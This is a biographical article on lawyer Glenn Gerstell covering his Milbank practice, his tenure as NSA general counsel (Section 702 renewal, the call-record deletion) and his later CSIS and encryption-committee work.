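# Glenn Gerstell: Milbank partner, NSA general counsel and CSIS adviser

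## What did Gerstell do before he joined the NSA?

Glenn S. Gerstell is an American lawyer who served as general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA) from August 2015 to January 2020. Before joining the NSA, he spent 39 years at the law firm Milbank, Tweed, Hadley & McCloy, where he worked mainly on telecommunications deals and ran three of the firm's offices at different times. Since leaving the government, he has been a senior adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). His CSIS biography, *Glenn S. Gerstell*, lists articles on technology and national security in the New York Times, the Washington Post, Politico and other publications.

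The NSA, based at Fort Meade, Maryland, intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks. Its general counsel is its chief lawyer, who advises the director, runs a legal office of about 100 attorneys and handles legal questions with the White House, Congress and other agencies. CSIS is a policy research institute in Washington, and Gerstell has used it as a base for commentary, public events and testimony to Congress.

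### Early years at Milbank

Gerstell earned his bachelor's degree from New York University in 1974 and his law degree from Columbia in 1976, according to The Daily Beast's *NSA Appoints Obama Bundler As New Top Lawyer* (2015). He joined Milbank the same year. According to *Glenn Gerstell*, Milbank's profile of its former partner, he was drawn to the firm by the example of partners who had moved between private practice and public office, such as the statesman John McCloy, whose name the firm carried. He also wanted a part in government, but only after "a traditional Wall Street practice" had made him a good lawyer. He began in bankruptcy, which he valued because it taught him how people and businesses behave in a crisis, and then moved to a broad range of transactions.

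Milbank asked Gerstell to move to its new Washington office in his fourth year as an associate. Its newest partner was Elliot Richardson, the former attorney general who resigned in 1973 rather than carry out President Nixon's order to fire the Watergate special prosecutor. Milbank describes as a highlight of Gerstell's career a "successful case" that he and Richardson argued before the US Supreme Court, but does not name the case.

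The case was almost certainly *Harlow v. Fitzgerald*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1982. FindLaw's copy of the opinion lists Richardson as the lawyer who argued for the petitioners and Gerstell as the only other lawyer on their briefs, so Gerstell helped prepare the written arguments.

The dispute began when A. Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force cost accountant, told a congressional subcommittee chaired by Senator William Proxmire in November 1968 that the C-5A transport plane was running far over budget. A year later the Air Force abolished his job in a reorganization. Fitzgerald sued, and the defendants eventually included Nixon and two White House aides, Bryce Harlow and Alexander Butterfield. Harlow, who handled relations with Congress, had discussed the dismissal with the Air Force secretary. Butterfield had circulated a memo reporting that Fitzgerald planned to "blow the whistle"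 on purchasing practices, and later advised against offering him another post. Both aides denied joining any conspiracy and asked the courts to throw out the claim before trial, arguing that their office made them immune.

Richardson argued their case on November 30, 1981. In the transcript, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Richard Nixon, Petitioner v. A. Ernest Fitzgerald* (1981), Richardson first argues that senior presidential advisers should have absolute immunity, meaning that nobody could sue them for damages over official acts. Richardson also offered the justices a narrower way to spare officials needless trials, which was to require the plaintiff to prove malice by clear and convincing evidence.

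The Court refused the absolute immunity, with one justice dissenting. The majority reasoned that if closeness to the president were enough, cabinet members would have to receive the same protection, which an earlier ruling had denied them. Aides with discretionary authority in national security or foreign policy might still qualify, but each would have to show that the particular function required it. The majority then changed the lesser protection, qualified immunity, in a way that helped officials a good deal. Until then, a plaintiff could defeat the defense by alleging bad faith, and because motive is a question for a jury, weak claims went on to long discovery and trial. The new test left out motive and made an official doing discretionary work liable only for violating a clearly established right that a reasonable person would have known about, a question a judge could often decide from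 the written filings.

The Court set aside the judgment against Harlow and Butterfield and sent the case back for the trial court to reconsider under that test. Calling this "successful" is fair but generous, because the aides lost the argument that Richardson had put first and left without a final ruling in their favor. But they won a rule that made suits like Fitzgerald's much easier to dismiss, and it became the foundation of the modern American law of qualified immunity.

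### Telephone companies for sale

Gerstell developed his main line of work in Asia. Milbank sent him to its new Singapore office and then to Hong Kong, and he stayed in the region for eight years. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, he recalled to Milbank, clients there were "literally pleading with us to take their work". Much of that work came from telephone companies. The World Bank was urging Indonesia, Thailand, Malaysia and others to privatize their telephone services, which for many of them were the state's most valuable asset, and one country after another did.

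Lawyers began work on a sale of this kind well before any buyer appeared. A state telephone service was often closer to a ministry than to a company, so somebody had to give it shares, settle which buildings, lines and debts belonged to it, and write the license under which it would operate once the state no longer ran it. Investors and banks had their own lawyers, who checked those documents and negotiated over risks such as a later government holding down call prices or a borrower missing a payment. The firm's announcement of Gerstell's NSA appointment, Milbank (2015), lists companies, lenders and equity investors among his clients and describes his work on cross-border infrastructure projects and acquisitions, particularly in the emerging markets of Asia and Latin America.

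He returned to Washington as a partner and used this experience in Latin America, where the same wave of sales was starting. Milbank's profile names only one deal, the 1998 privatization of Telebras, Brazil's state telephone monopoly.

That sale required a constitutional amendment. The Practice's *Calling All Corporate Lawyers* (2018) summarizes research by Fabio de Sá e Silva and David Trubek, who interviewed 25 lawyers and other professionals from the Brazilian telecommunications sector. Corporate lawyers first tried to let private money in under the existing law, but could not make investors feel safe. An amendment in 1995 ended the state monopoly. In 1997 Brazil created an independent regulator, ANATEL, based on an American model. The model fit Brazilian legal categories so badly that the corporate lawyers brought in public law scholars to help design the agency.

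The company was then divided. The Los Angeles Times' *Brazil Reorganizes Phone Company to Boost Competition* reported that the government first planned to create nine wireless companies and three fixed-line operators, with the hope that asset sales would raise $30 billion. The final version had eight cellular companies, three regional landline companies and the long-distance carrier, Embratel. Telebrás' *Form 20-F*, its annual report for 2002 to US regulators, describes the legal mechanics. Telebrás had operated through 28 subsidiaries. In May 1998 it used a *cisão*, the split-up procedure in Brazilian corporate law, to create twelve new holding companies, and transferred to them its shares in the subsidiaries, all its long-term debt and nearly all its other assets and liabilities.

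The government then put its own shareholding in each of the twelve companies up for sale. This was about 21 percent of Telebras, according to Gregson (1998), in *BRAZIL TO SELL STAKE IN TELEBRAS*, but it carried control. Of the company's two classes of stock, only the common shares had full voting rights, so a fifth of the capital could be enough to run the business. Under the rules Gregson described, buyers would submit sealed bids for each company, and the top two bidders would compete in a live auction if less than 10 percent separated them.

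Opponents went to court at almost every step. Before the sale, a federal tribunal upheld a preliminary ruling against the split, on the ground that the constitution required a specific law to create new companies. The auction, planned for July 15, took place on July 29. CNNfn's *'Baby Bras' hit the market* (1998) reported that trade unions and left-wing groups won injunctions that morning against the sale of five of the twelve companies, and that the government's side had them struck down the same day. In Rio de Janeiro the police fired bullets and tear gas at thousands of demonstrators. The work also involved New York, because American investors already held Telebras through depositary receipts, which are certificates representing foreign shares, and securities of the new companies were to trade there after the auction.

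CNNfn had put the expected proceeds at $14 billion, but the government received nearly $19 billion, according to RCR Wireless' *BRAZIL PRIVATIZATION NETS $19 BILLION*. Portugal Telecom paid more than $3 billion for the São Paulo cellular company, against a minimum bid of $930 million, and the American carrier MCI bought Embratel for about $2.3 billion. A consultant quoted by RCR Wireless attributed the prices to pent-up demand, as some 4.5 million Brazilians were on waiting lists for a landline. The legal work continued for years after the sale. At the end of 2002 the old Telebras still existed as a shell, defending lawsuits over the reorganization, and it could not dissolve until the courts had ruled on the position of employees it had lent to ANATEL.

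Milbank's role in the Telebras privatization is hard to establish. The firm lists Gerstell's Telebras work as part of his Latin American practice but does not say whom he represented. The Brazilian firm BMA claims on its practice page, *Telecommunications*, that it was the only law firm to act for the Brazilian government in the privatization. If that is literally true, Milbank's client was somebody else, perhaps a bidder, a bank or one of the companies for sale. If BMA meant only that no other Brazilian firm acted for the government, an American firm could have worked alongside it. Either way, it would be wrong to credit Gerstell with designing the sale.

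### Running offices, sitting on boards

Gerstell was also a manager for much of his career, as managing partner in Singapore and Hong Kong and then for 18 years in Washington. When he retired, he headed the firm's global communications practice and its India practice. He credited his style to older colleagues, including Frank Musselman and William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA. Musselman liked to say that being really nice and being really nasty both got things done, and Gerstell said he had chosen to be nice.

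Gerstell's public service before 2015 was part-time, alongside his law practice. He taught as an adjunct professor at Georgetown's law school and at New York Law School (NSA, 2015). For more than two decades he was outside counsel to the American Academy of Diplomacy, which elected him a member. Milbank said in 2015 that he was the only member who had not been a diplomat. He was also a trustee of the Federal City Council, a non-partisan group concerned with Washington's affairs, and a director of Trickle Up, a charity that fights extreme poverty.

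Of Gerstell's local posts, the one with the most direct responsibility was chairman of the board of the District of Columbia Water and Sewer Authority, which he held from 2001 to 2007. Lead contamination in the city's drinking water became public in 2004, midway through his term, and the episode is a natural test of his record as a public official. The usual accounts of his career don't describe what critics said of the board or how he and the other members answered. Milbank listed the chairmanship among his civic work without mentioning the lead, The Daily Beast gave only the dates, and the NSA left the water authority out of its announcement.

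In 2011 President Obama appointed Gerstell to the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the president and the executive branch on security threats to infrastructure such as power, water and telecommunications. He served part-time and unpaid until 2015. From 2013 to 2015 he also served on the District of Columbia Homeland Security Commission, which oversees the city's emergency response and its readiness for attacks and disasters. Both posts suited his background, which included decades of work on telephone networks and six years chairing a water utility's board, and they gave him some familiarity with cybersecurity and homeland security. It is less clear how much he contributed, because his biographies don't link him to any particular report or recommendation. Neither body did intelligence work, and The Daily Beast noted his lack of intelligence experience when it broke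 the news of his NSA appointment.

Gerstell told the legal publication Lawdragon that he had expected to spend a few years in private practice and then become a federal government lawyer, but the work at Milbank was so varied that he "got stuck in a (wonderful) rut". He began looking to leave as he approached the firm's mandatory retirement age of 65. He retired on June 30, 2015, and was sworn in at Fort Meade on August 3.

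## How did he become NSA general counsel, and what did the job involve?

Gerstell got the job after another candidate dropped out. The previous general counsel, Rajesh De, left in March 2015. In May, The Daily Beast's *Former Bush National Security Official To Be NSA's Top Lawyer* (2015) reported that Matthew Waxman would succeed him. Waxman, a Columbia law professor, had run detainee policy at the Pentagon under President George W. Bush and was already being vetted for a security clearance. He withdrew because of a family health issue, and in July The Daily Beast reported that Gerstell was the new choice.

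Gerstell had been looking for a government post and finding it harder than he expected. He told Lawdragon that it was difficult for an outsider to enter at a senior level late in a president's second term, because there were always deputies hoping to move up when their boss left. Then a friend who was the Pentagon's general counsel called and urged him to apply to the NSA. Gerstell first thought the friend had dialed the wrong number. According to ACC Docket's *What Does it Take to Lead NSA's Legal Team?*, he went through a series of interviews without much confidence because he assumed the agency would want somebody with more public service experience.

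The Daily Beast had the same doubt. Earlier general counsels had come from senior positions in the White House and the Justice Department, while Gerstell's résumé showed no deep experience with intelligence. The outlet also described him as an Obama "bundler", someone who collects campaign contributions from other donors. He had raised at least $50,000 for the president's 2012 campaign, and between 1990 and 2012 he gave or collected more than $112,000 for federal candidates. The post is not a political appointment and does not require Senate confirmation, so he had no confirmation hearing.

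The main argument for appointing him was his management experience. People familiar with the appointment told The Daily Beast that running a large law firm would prepare him to run a large legal department, which advised on contracts and procurement as well as surveillance. His friend at the Pentagon had made a similar point, and had also cited his part-time work on homeland security and infrastructure. Admiral Michael Rogers, the NSA's director, said that Gerstell's management and international experience would bring "a fresh perspective".

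No source links the fundraising to his selection, and the earlier choice of a former Bush official makes it less likely that the post was a reward for donors. A far more political dispute arose after he left. In November 2020, the job went to Michael Ellis, a political appointee in the Trump White House, over the NSA director's opposition, according to The Record's *NSA quietly appoints new top lawyer*.

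### The legal office

The office had six branches, which dealt with intelligence law, administrative and ethics law, cybersecurity law, litigation, legislation and acquisition law. Its lawyers answered questions about everything from real estate to international cyberattacks. Gerstell told Lawdragon that he could not hope to match their decades of experience and relied on them for expertise. He spent much of his first year learning what the NSA did.

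It is unclear how many lawyers he inherited. He told ACC Docket in 2020 that the office had only 55 when he arrived, which he called "woefully under-resourced", and over 100 when he left. But The Daily Beast reported more than 100 in both May and July 2015, as did Milbank that August, and Gerstell spoke of roughly 100 in 2016. The 2015 figures may have included unfilled positions, but no source says so. The claim that he nearly doubled the office is based on his own account.

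He found coordinating with other agencies the most demanding and most fascinating part of the job. One example was Privacy Shield, an agreement on protecting personal data transferred from Europe to the United States. The State and Commerce Departments led the negotiations, but the NSA was heavily involved because Europeans were worried about American surveillance. Gerstell reviewed drafts and took part in the policy discussions between agencies. By late 2016 his lawyers were helping to write the procedures for carrying out the agreement, including those for handling complaints about surveillance. The European Union's highest court struck down Privacy Shield in July 2020, after he had left, largely because of US surveillance law.

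The NSA also could not decide alone what to do about software flaws it found. When the agency finds a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, it can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into an adversary's systems, or it can report it so that everyone can fix it. If the flaw stays secret, a hostile government or a criminal may find it too and use it against Americans. Gerstell told ACC Docket that the White House runs a formal procedure for these decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Officials weigh the benefit to cybersecurity against the need to collect intelligence, and they consider whether an announcement would reveal how the government found the flaw, which could make that method useless. He said he had noticed a trend toward telling the public more, and shortly before he left, the NSA publicly disclosed a flaw in Windows 10. Neither that disclosure nor his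 description shows how often the government chooses secrecy.

The general counsel had also become one of the people who spoke publicly for the NSA. Before Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about its surveillance programs in 2013, the agency usually answered questions with "no comment". Columbia Law School's *A Transparent Top Secret Organization?* describes an October 2016 event where Gerstell discussed his work before an audience of students. Waxman, who had nearly taken the general counsel job himself, moderated and pressed Gerstell on encryption. Gerstell agreed that terrorists' use of encrypted messaging was an obstacle for the agency.

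Gerstell's main argument for openness was that the public would better understand the agency if it knew the rules. He gave Li a less self-interested reason in *Transparency has become part of the NSA mission, its GC says*, arguing that widely known rules make it harder for a future official to misuse the agency's powers. He also said the agency would have become more public even without Snowden, because cybersecurity was bringing part of its work into the open.

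### How Section 702 works

The largest legal task of his tenure was the renewal of Section 702, the part of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) that allows the government to monitor foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. Congress added it in 2008 because technology had changed. When FISA became law in 1978, most international communications that the government monitored traveled by radio or satellite and fell outside the act. By the 2000s, foreigners were using American email services, and their messages passed through cables and servers in the United States. To get a foreigner's email from an American company, the government often had to show a judge probable cause to believe the person was an agent of a foreign power. The applications were long and could take weeks.

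Section 702 removed the need for a separate court order for each target. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014) gives the fullest public account of how Section 702 worked when Gerstell arrived. The board (PCLOB) is a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs for their effect on privacy.

Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit certifications to the FISA court, which works mostly in secret. The certifications describe the kinds of foreign intelligence the government wants, such as information about terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, but do not name the people it will monitor. The court also reviews the targeting procedures, which are meant to ensure that every target is a foreigner outside the United States, and the minimization procedures, which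 limit what agencies may do with information about Americans.

Once the court approves, NSA analysts choose the targets. A target can be any foreigner reasonably believed to be abroad and likely to communicate the kind of intelligence that a certification covers. The person need not be suspected of terrorism, spying or any other wrongdoing. Analysts then identify a "selector", such as the person's email address or phone number. In 2013 the government had 89,138 targets.

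The collection takes two forms. Under PRISM, the government gives a selector to a company such as an internet provider, which must hand over messages to or from that selector. Under "upstream" collection, the companies that run the main cables and switches of the telecommunications network help the NSA pick out messages and phone calls in transit. The NSA receives all the material, and the CIA and FBI receive part of what comes through PRISM.

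Americans' messages enter these databases whenever an American is in contact with a target. This is called incidental collection. The agencies can keep such messages for years, subject to the minimization rules, and may search the databases using an American's name or email address. Gerstell told Lawdragon that Americans' communications "might be unintentionally scooped up", which understates the matter. The PCLOB called this collection an expected result of monitoring foreigners and warned against thinking of it as rare or unimportant. It noted that one purpose of the program is to find communications between foreign targets and people in the United States. Nobody knew how many of Americans' messages the government held.

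Senior NSA analysts approve each target, and lawyers from the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence later review the decision. The agencies report violations to the FISA court and report on the program to congressional committees. But the court does not approve individual targets or review them later, which is the biggest difference from an ordinary warrant.

Gerstell liked to cite the PCLOB's conclusion that the core of the program met the standards of the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. But the board also said that some features outside the core came close to the constitutional line, including the unknown extent of incidental collection and the searches for Americans' communications.

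### The campaign to renew it

Section 702 was due to expire on December 31, 2017. Gerstell's lawyers took part in discussions with Congress, oversight bodies and privacy advocates, and helped decide which details of the program the government could make public. Gerstell also made the case for Section 702 himself, at greatest length in a speech at the Robert S. Strauss Center in September 2017. *NSA General Counsel Glenn Gerstell Remarks on Section 702 Oversight* (Kahn, 2017) contains the text of the speech.

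Gerstell spent much of the speech disputing the charge that the FISA court was a "rubber stamp". He cited his experience of standing before its chief judge at a hearing on an NSA violation. In 2011, he recalled, the court found part of the upstream collection deficient on statutory and constitutional grounds and gave the government 30 days to correct it. In 2015 it appointed an outside lawyer to help examine searches for Americans' information. The court approved those searches but demanded three reports on how the agencies were following their rules.

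These examples show that the judges asked hard questions and sometimes forced changes, but they don't address the objection that no judge looks at individual targets. Gerstell's example of review by an ordinary court is the case of Mohamed Mohamud, who was convicted of trying to bomb a Christmas tree lighting in Portland, Oregon. Mohamud challenged the use of Section 702 in his case and lost in two federal courts. But he could bring the challenge only because the government told him about the surveillance, and it did so after the jury had convicted him.

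The campaign extended well beyond the NSA's legal office. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2017, the witnesses were the director of national intelligence, the deputy attorney general, Admiral Rogers and the acting director of the FBI. In December, the heads of the main agencies said in a joint statement published by the Justice Department that they accepted "reasonable reforms" but opposed anything that would make the program less effective. They warned that they would have to start winding the program down well before the existing court approvals ran out in April 2018.

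Congress missed the original deadline and extended it to January 19 (Kahn, 2017, *The Year in Review*). On January 11 the House rejected the USA Rights Act, a rival bill with stronger privacy protections. It then passed the renewal by 256 votes to 164 (FPRI, 2018), despite confusion that morning over tweets by President Trump that seemed to contradict his administration's position. The Senate passed it a week later by 65 to 34, one day before the deadline (Kohse, 2018, *Summary*). Trump signed the act on January 19 but said he would have preferred a permanent renewal (Trump, 2018). The act extended the law to the end of 2023 and added a new procedure for some searches of the data.

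The agencies had won most of what they wanted. Gerstell led the NSA's legal work on the renewal and defended the program in public, but there is no evidence that his arguments changed particular votes. He later gave an insider's account of the effort on a podcast, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Episode 203*.

### Did Section 702 stop the subway plot?

Gerstell cited the case of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in September 2009, to show what the program could do. He told Lawdragon that the NSA had intercepted emails about bomb making from an Al Qaeda courier in Pakistan to someone in the United States. The NSA passed the information to the FBI, which identified Zazi and tracked him to New York.

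The PCLOB's account is nearly the same, except that the emails go in the other direction. The NSA was monitoring the courier's address under Section 702 when an unknown person in the United States wrote to it, urgently asking for the right mixture of ingredients for explosives. The FBI used a national security letter, a demand for records that needs no judge's approval, to identify the writer as Zazi, who lived near Denver. Agents followed him as he drove to New York, where he and his associates meant to attack within the week. He realized they were watching him and went back to Colorado, where the FBI arrested him. The board concluded that without the first tip the plot "might have succeeded".

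Critics accept that the email mattered but doubt that the government needed Section 702 to get it. Bergen, Sterman and colleagues (2014), in *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, traced the lead to a British intelligence operation that had linked the courier's email address to Al Qaeda in April 2009, about five months before Zazi wrote to it. The British had passed this on to the Americans, and Bergen and his colleagues argued that it would have been enough for a traditional warrant. BuzzFeed News' *Public Documents Contradict Claim Email Spying Foiled Terror* reached the same conclusion and added that British officials had taken credit for the discovery in the press that November. According to Talking Points Memo's *NYC Bomb Plot Details Settle Little In NSA Debate*, the FBI regularly monitored email accounts linked to terrorists even before the law changed, but it had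 to get a warrant first.

The critics have the better argument on this case. The PCLOB's sentence is about the value of the tip, and the board conceded that the traditional process might have worked in some cases like this one. The address was known to be Al Qaeda's and had been identified months in advance, so the government is unlikely to find many easier cases for a warrant. Monitoring the courier was useful, but the plot does not show that the government had to do it without an individual court order.

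The case for Section 702 is stronger when it rests on numbers. Nobody could prepare tens of thousands of traditional applications a year, and many useful targets would not meet the legal test for one. The PCLOB reviewed about 30 cases in which the program provided the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots, and about 20 more in which it helped an existing investigation. Most of these cases involved only foreign countries. Bergen and colleagues looked at 225 people charged with or killed in connection with terrorism since 2001, nearly all of them in the United States, and found that Section 702 played a role in just 4.4 percent of cases. The two counts are compatible, because a program aimed at foreigners abroad should produce most of its results abroad.

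Gerstell's other example fits this better. He opened his 2017 speech with Hajji Iman, a former schoolteacher who became second-in-command of ISIS. The NSA and its partners searched for him for over two years, and US forces killed him in March 2016 while trying to capture him. Gerstell said the search had succeeded "primarily" because of Section 702. The public can't check that claim, but Hajji Iman was the kind of target Congress wrote the law for. But Zazi remained the more popular example. The Washington Times (2018) called the case one of the most important arguments for renewal, and the government used it in its own *Guide to Section 702 Value Examples*.

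### Rules and violations

The NSA gave up one part of Section 702 collection while Congress was preparing to debate the law. Until 2017, its upstream collection gathered messages "about" a target as well as those to or from one. If two people who were not targets exchanged an email with a target's address in the text, the NSA could collect it. Americans who had never been in touch with a target therefore risked having their messages collected.

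In April 2017 the NSA (2017) announced that it would stop collecting "about" messages, which mention a target but are not to or from one, and delete the vast majority of the upstream internet messages it already held. It had found that its analysts broke the rules on searching this material for information about Americans, and had reported the violations to the FISA court. The court twice extended its review of the annual certifications. The agency could not filter out all "about" messages without also losing some that were to or from targets, and it accepted that loss.

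In his speech, Gerstell called this the "most prudent course of action". The Intercept's *NSA Backs Down on Major Surveillance Program* (2017) argued that it wasn't really voluntary, because the court had been unwilling to renew its approval while the problem continued. Both descriptions can be true, since the NSA chose the remedy under pressure from a court whose approval it needed. No source shows what Gerstell himself advised.

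A larger failure came to light in 2018, in a separate program. Snowden had revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and in 2015 Congress ended that practice with the USA Freedom Act. Under the act, phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA would need a court order to get those connected to a suspect. The records showed who had called or texted whom and when, but not what they said. For each suspicious number, the companies supplied the numbers in contact with it and then the numbers in contact with those. As a result, the NSA collected more than 534 million records in 2017 from orders on 40 targets (Riechmann and George, 2018, *NSA deletion of call records raising questions*).

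On May 23, 2018, the agency began deleting all of the roughly 685 million records it had collected under the program since 2015. The NSA (2018) announced the deletion five weeks later. Its analysts had noticed "technical irregularities" in the data, and it had received records that it had no authority to hold. According to the Benton Institute's *NSA Purges Hundreds of Millions of Call and Text Records*, Gerstell said that one or more phone companies, which he would not name, had sent files that mixed accurate records with numbers the targets had never contacted.

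David Kris, a former senior national security official at the Justice Department, told Riechmann and George that three years of work had been "all worthless". An NSA spokesman disagreed, saying the agency had found the problem, fixed it and rechecked its intelligence reports. Senator Ron Wyden, usually a critic of the NSA, blamed the phone companies. The digital rights group EFF (2018) recalled that Gerstell had said the agency was "confident" it could run the new system within the law, and called that confidence misplaced.

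The NSA Office of the Inspector General later found that the deletion had generally worked. But the ACLU's *New Documents Reveal NSA Improperly Collected Americans' Call Records Yet Again* showed that the agency had improperly collected call records in November 2017 and again in February 2018. The NSA eventually decided not to ask Congress to renew the program, according to Landau and Lubin (2020).

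After leaving the NSA, Gerstell told ACC Docket that its "extraordinary culture of compliance" had surprised him. He said that company lawyers often complain that their clients ignore them, but his clients cared about following the law to the letter. He thought the NSA might be the most heavily regulated entity on earth, and considered that a good thing.

emptywheel's *NSA Continually Violating FISA Since 2004* (2018) takes almost the opposite view. The blog lists violations in every period from 2004 to 2018, including a search tool for Americans overseas whose use broke the rules 85 percent of the time. These failures are hard to reconcile with the idea that NSA staff "scrupulously" followed the rules, as ACC Docket summarized Gerstell's view. They fit better with a narrower claim, that people at the agency meant to obey the law and reported themselves when they found they had not. The PCLOB,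 which saw classified evidence, found no intentional abuse of Section 702 and attributed many of the violations to the program's technical complexity. But good intentions did not keep the NSA from holding records it had no right to, sometimes for years.

Gerstell retired from the NSA on January 31, 2020, after four and a half years. He made his last public appearance as general counsel three days earlier, at a cybersecurity conference for company lawyers. His Federalist Society biography lists three medals for his government service, one each from the NSA, the secretary of defense and the wider intelligence community.

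## What has he done since leaving the NSA in 2020?

Gerstell joined CSIS soon after he left the NSA. He is a non-resident senior adviser to its International Security Program, so he is not on the institute's full-time staff. CSIS published a commentary by him on public health surveillance in April 2020 and a podcast on privacy and electronic intelligence that August. He testified to Congress in April 2021. His CSIS events have covered the SolarWinds cyberattack, Section 702 and counterintelligence. The latest one listed, in May 2025, was about whether the rule of law helps or hinders national security.

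He also writes for newspapers and appears as a guest commentator on CNN, MSNBC and NPR. CSIS lists 30 such items. Seven of the latest eight, from February 2024 to January 2025, are about China, mostly TikTok and Chinese hacking.

In September 2022 Gerstell also joined BGS (Beacon Global Strategies), a Washington firm that advises companies on national security and government policy. BGS published his biography but did not describe his work for the firm or name the clients he advised. According to the National Press Club's *Glenn Gerstell, Former NSA General Counsel*, he is also a speaker, a consultant and a corporate board member "in a variety of industries". The club did not name the companies, and his speaking fees are not public.

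These ties matter because companies hire such advisers to help them with the kinds of government decisions that Gerstell discusses in public. A restriction on Chinese technology, for example, can take away one company's supplier and another's competitor. There is no evidence that a client has influenced anything he has said or written. But readers can't check without knowing who the clients are, and his CSIS profile mentions neither BGS nor his board seats.

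In August 2026, the American Security Project, a Washington research group, and the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, an association for the intelligence field, both still listed him as a senior adviser at CSIS. It is less clear whether he is still at BGS. The firm's team page listed him in November 2024, but his 2026 profiles don't mention the firm. They also leave out his board seats, so the omission is weak evidence that he has left.

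According to CSIS, he has received the NSA's Distinguished Civilian Service Medal, the defense secretary's medal for exceptional civilian service and the National Intelligence Distinguished Service Medal.

### The encryption study

From September 2020 to September 2021, Gerstell served on a 14-member committee that met online every two weeks to study the future of encryption. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that advises the government, set up the committee. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, requested and paid for the study. Most members were specialists in cryptography and computer science from universities and companies, and Gerstell was one of a few lawyers. The committee published its conclusions in *Cryptography and the Intelligence Community* (2022).

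Intelligence agencies use encryption to protect their own secrets and try to break others' encryption, so a single advance can both help and hurt them. The committee had to describe how the balance between the two might change over the next 10 to 20 years and what each possibility would mean for national security.

Quantum computers were a particular reason for the study. Much of the internet's security depends on public-key encryption, in which anyone can use a published key to encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can read it. The two keys are related by a mathematical problem that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful time, but a large enough quantum computer could. Researchers have developed new encryption methods that they believe would withstand such a machine, but adopting them means replacing a vast amount of software and some hardware.

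The National Academies committee chose three factors that would shape the future of encryption and considered two extremes for each, without trying to predict what would happen. Scientific advances could be predictable or disruptive, society and governance global or fragmented, and computer systems mature or chaotic. The committee studied three of the eight resulting scenarios in depth.

In "A Brave and Expensive New World", somebody builds a powerful quantum computer, but defenders have the advantage because governments and companies have already invested in better security and moved to new encryption. In "The Known World, Only More So", there is no major breakthrough, but systems remain insecure and attackers keep the upper hand. In "Colony Collapse", somebody finds a much faster way for ordinary computers to factor large numbers, which would make the public-key encryption now in use far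 easier to break. A roomful of powerful servers might be enough to break it. Such a discovery could also come with less warning than a quantum computer, and more countries could use it.

All three scenarios assume a politically fragmented world. The committee chose them because they were plausible and would give the intelligence agencies the most challenges and opportunities, so it did not examine a more cooperative future in the same depth.

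The committee's most practical finding, which had little to do with quantum computers, was that the weakest points in every scenario were software bugs and other problems outside the encryption itself. If a program fails to protect its keys, an attacker can read the messages without breaking the encryption. The move to new encryption would probably introduce more faults of this kind, and the committee saw "little reason for optimism" that software would improve.

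The National Academies committee also concluded that the US intelligence agencies were losing their lead in encryption as China and other adversaries advanced and academic research continued, especially in Europe. The United States had too few security specialists, and most of the public expertise in applied cryptography was abroad. The committee considered the concern that had prompted the study "well founded", but its members had no access to classified information, so they could not consider what the NSA or its rivals might be able to do in secret.

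These were joint findings, and it isn't possible to tell which parts Gerstell wrote or influenced. One concerned encrypted messaging, which he had described at the NSA as an obstacle when terrorists used it. Some governments want to require companies to give the police a way into encrypted messages. The committee called such requirements a "double-edged sword" because they might help investigators but would also give hostile hackers something to attack. As a member, Gerstell shared responsibility for that wording, but readers can't infer from it whether he would support a particular law.

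### The Hunter Biden letter

A month after the committee began meeting, Gerstell signed the letter that later put him on a presidential blacklist. In October 2020, shortly before the election between President Trump and Joe Biden, the New York Post published emails that it said came from a laptop belonging to Biden's son Hunter. He had reportedly left the laptop at a Delaware repair shop, and the Post got a copy of the hard drive from Rudy Giuliani, Trump's personal lawyer. Many of the emails dealt with Hunter Biden's time on the board of Burisma, a Ukrainian gas company.

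On October 19, Gerstell and 50 other former officials, most of them from the CIA, responded with the *Public Statement on the Hunter Biden Emails* (2020). They wrote that the emergence of the emails had "all the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation". They said they did not know whether the emails were genuine and that "we do not have evidence of Russian involvement", but that their experience made them "deeply suspicious".

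The signers' reasons were circumstantial. Russia wanted to damage Biden's candidacy, and in 2016 it had stolen and released documents to influence an election. According to press reports, Russian hackers had broken into Burisma's email in 2019. A Ukrainian politician whom the US Treasury had identified as a Russian agent had given Giuliani material about Burisma and Hunter Biden. The signers also cited reports that intelligence agencies had warned the White House about Russian attempts to use Giuliani, and that federal authorities were looking into a possible Russian role in the emails. They acknowledged not knowing whether these last reports were accurate.

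The signers were less careful further down the letter, where they referred to "our view that the Russians are involved", which is much firmer than a suspicion. Politico went further in its headline that day, reporting that dozens of former intelligence officials had called the story Russian disinformation. The signers had not said that the emails were false, and one of the Russian methods they described was releasing accurate information.

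Trump's director of national intelligence, John Ratcliffe, said at the time that no intelligence supported the idea of Russian involvement, and the FBI told Congress that it had nothing to add. NBC New York's *Trump's canceling of security clearances is unprecedented, partisan, experts say* reports that some of the material on the hard drive later turned out to be authentic and became evidence in the Justice Department's criminal investigation of Hunter Biden. A jury convicted him on gun charges and he pleaded guilty to tax offenses, but prosecutors did not accuse him of corrupt dealings in Ukraine. His father pardoned him in December 2024.

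No public evidence has shown that Russia stole and leaked the emails, and the suspicion that it did now looks mistaken. The emails' authenticity does not by itself disprove what the signers wrote, since Russia could have stolen and leaked real emails.

Critics also objected to how the letter came about. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, told the House Judiciary Committee that he had organized it after talking with Antony Blinken, then working for the Biden campaign. Morell said one aim was to help Biden win, according to *Hidden Hand*, the conservative Washington Free Beacon's account of what the committee's Republicans had revealed. In the House Intelligence Committee's *The Intelligence Community 51*, which drew on internal CIA emails, Republicans later accused CIA contractors of colluding with the campaign.

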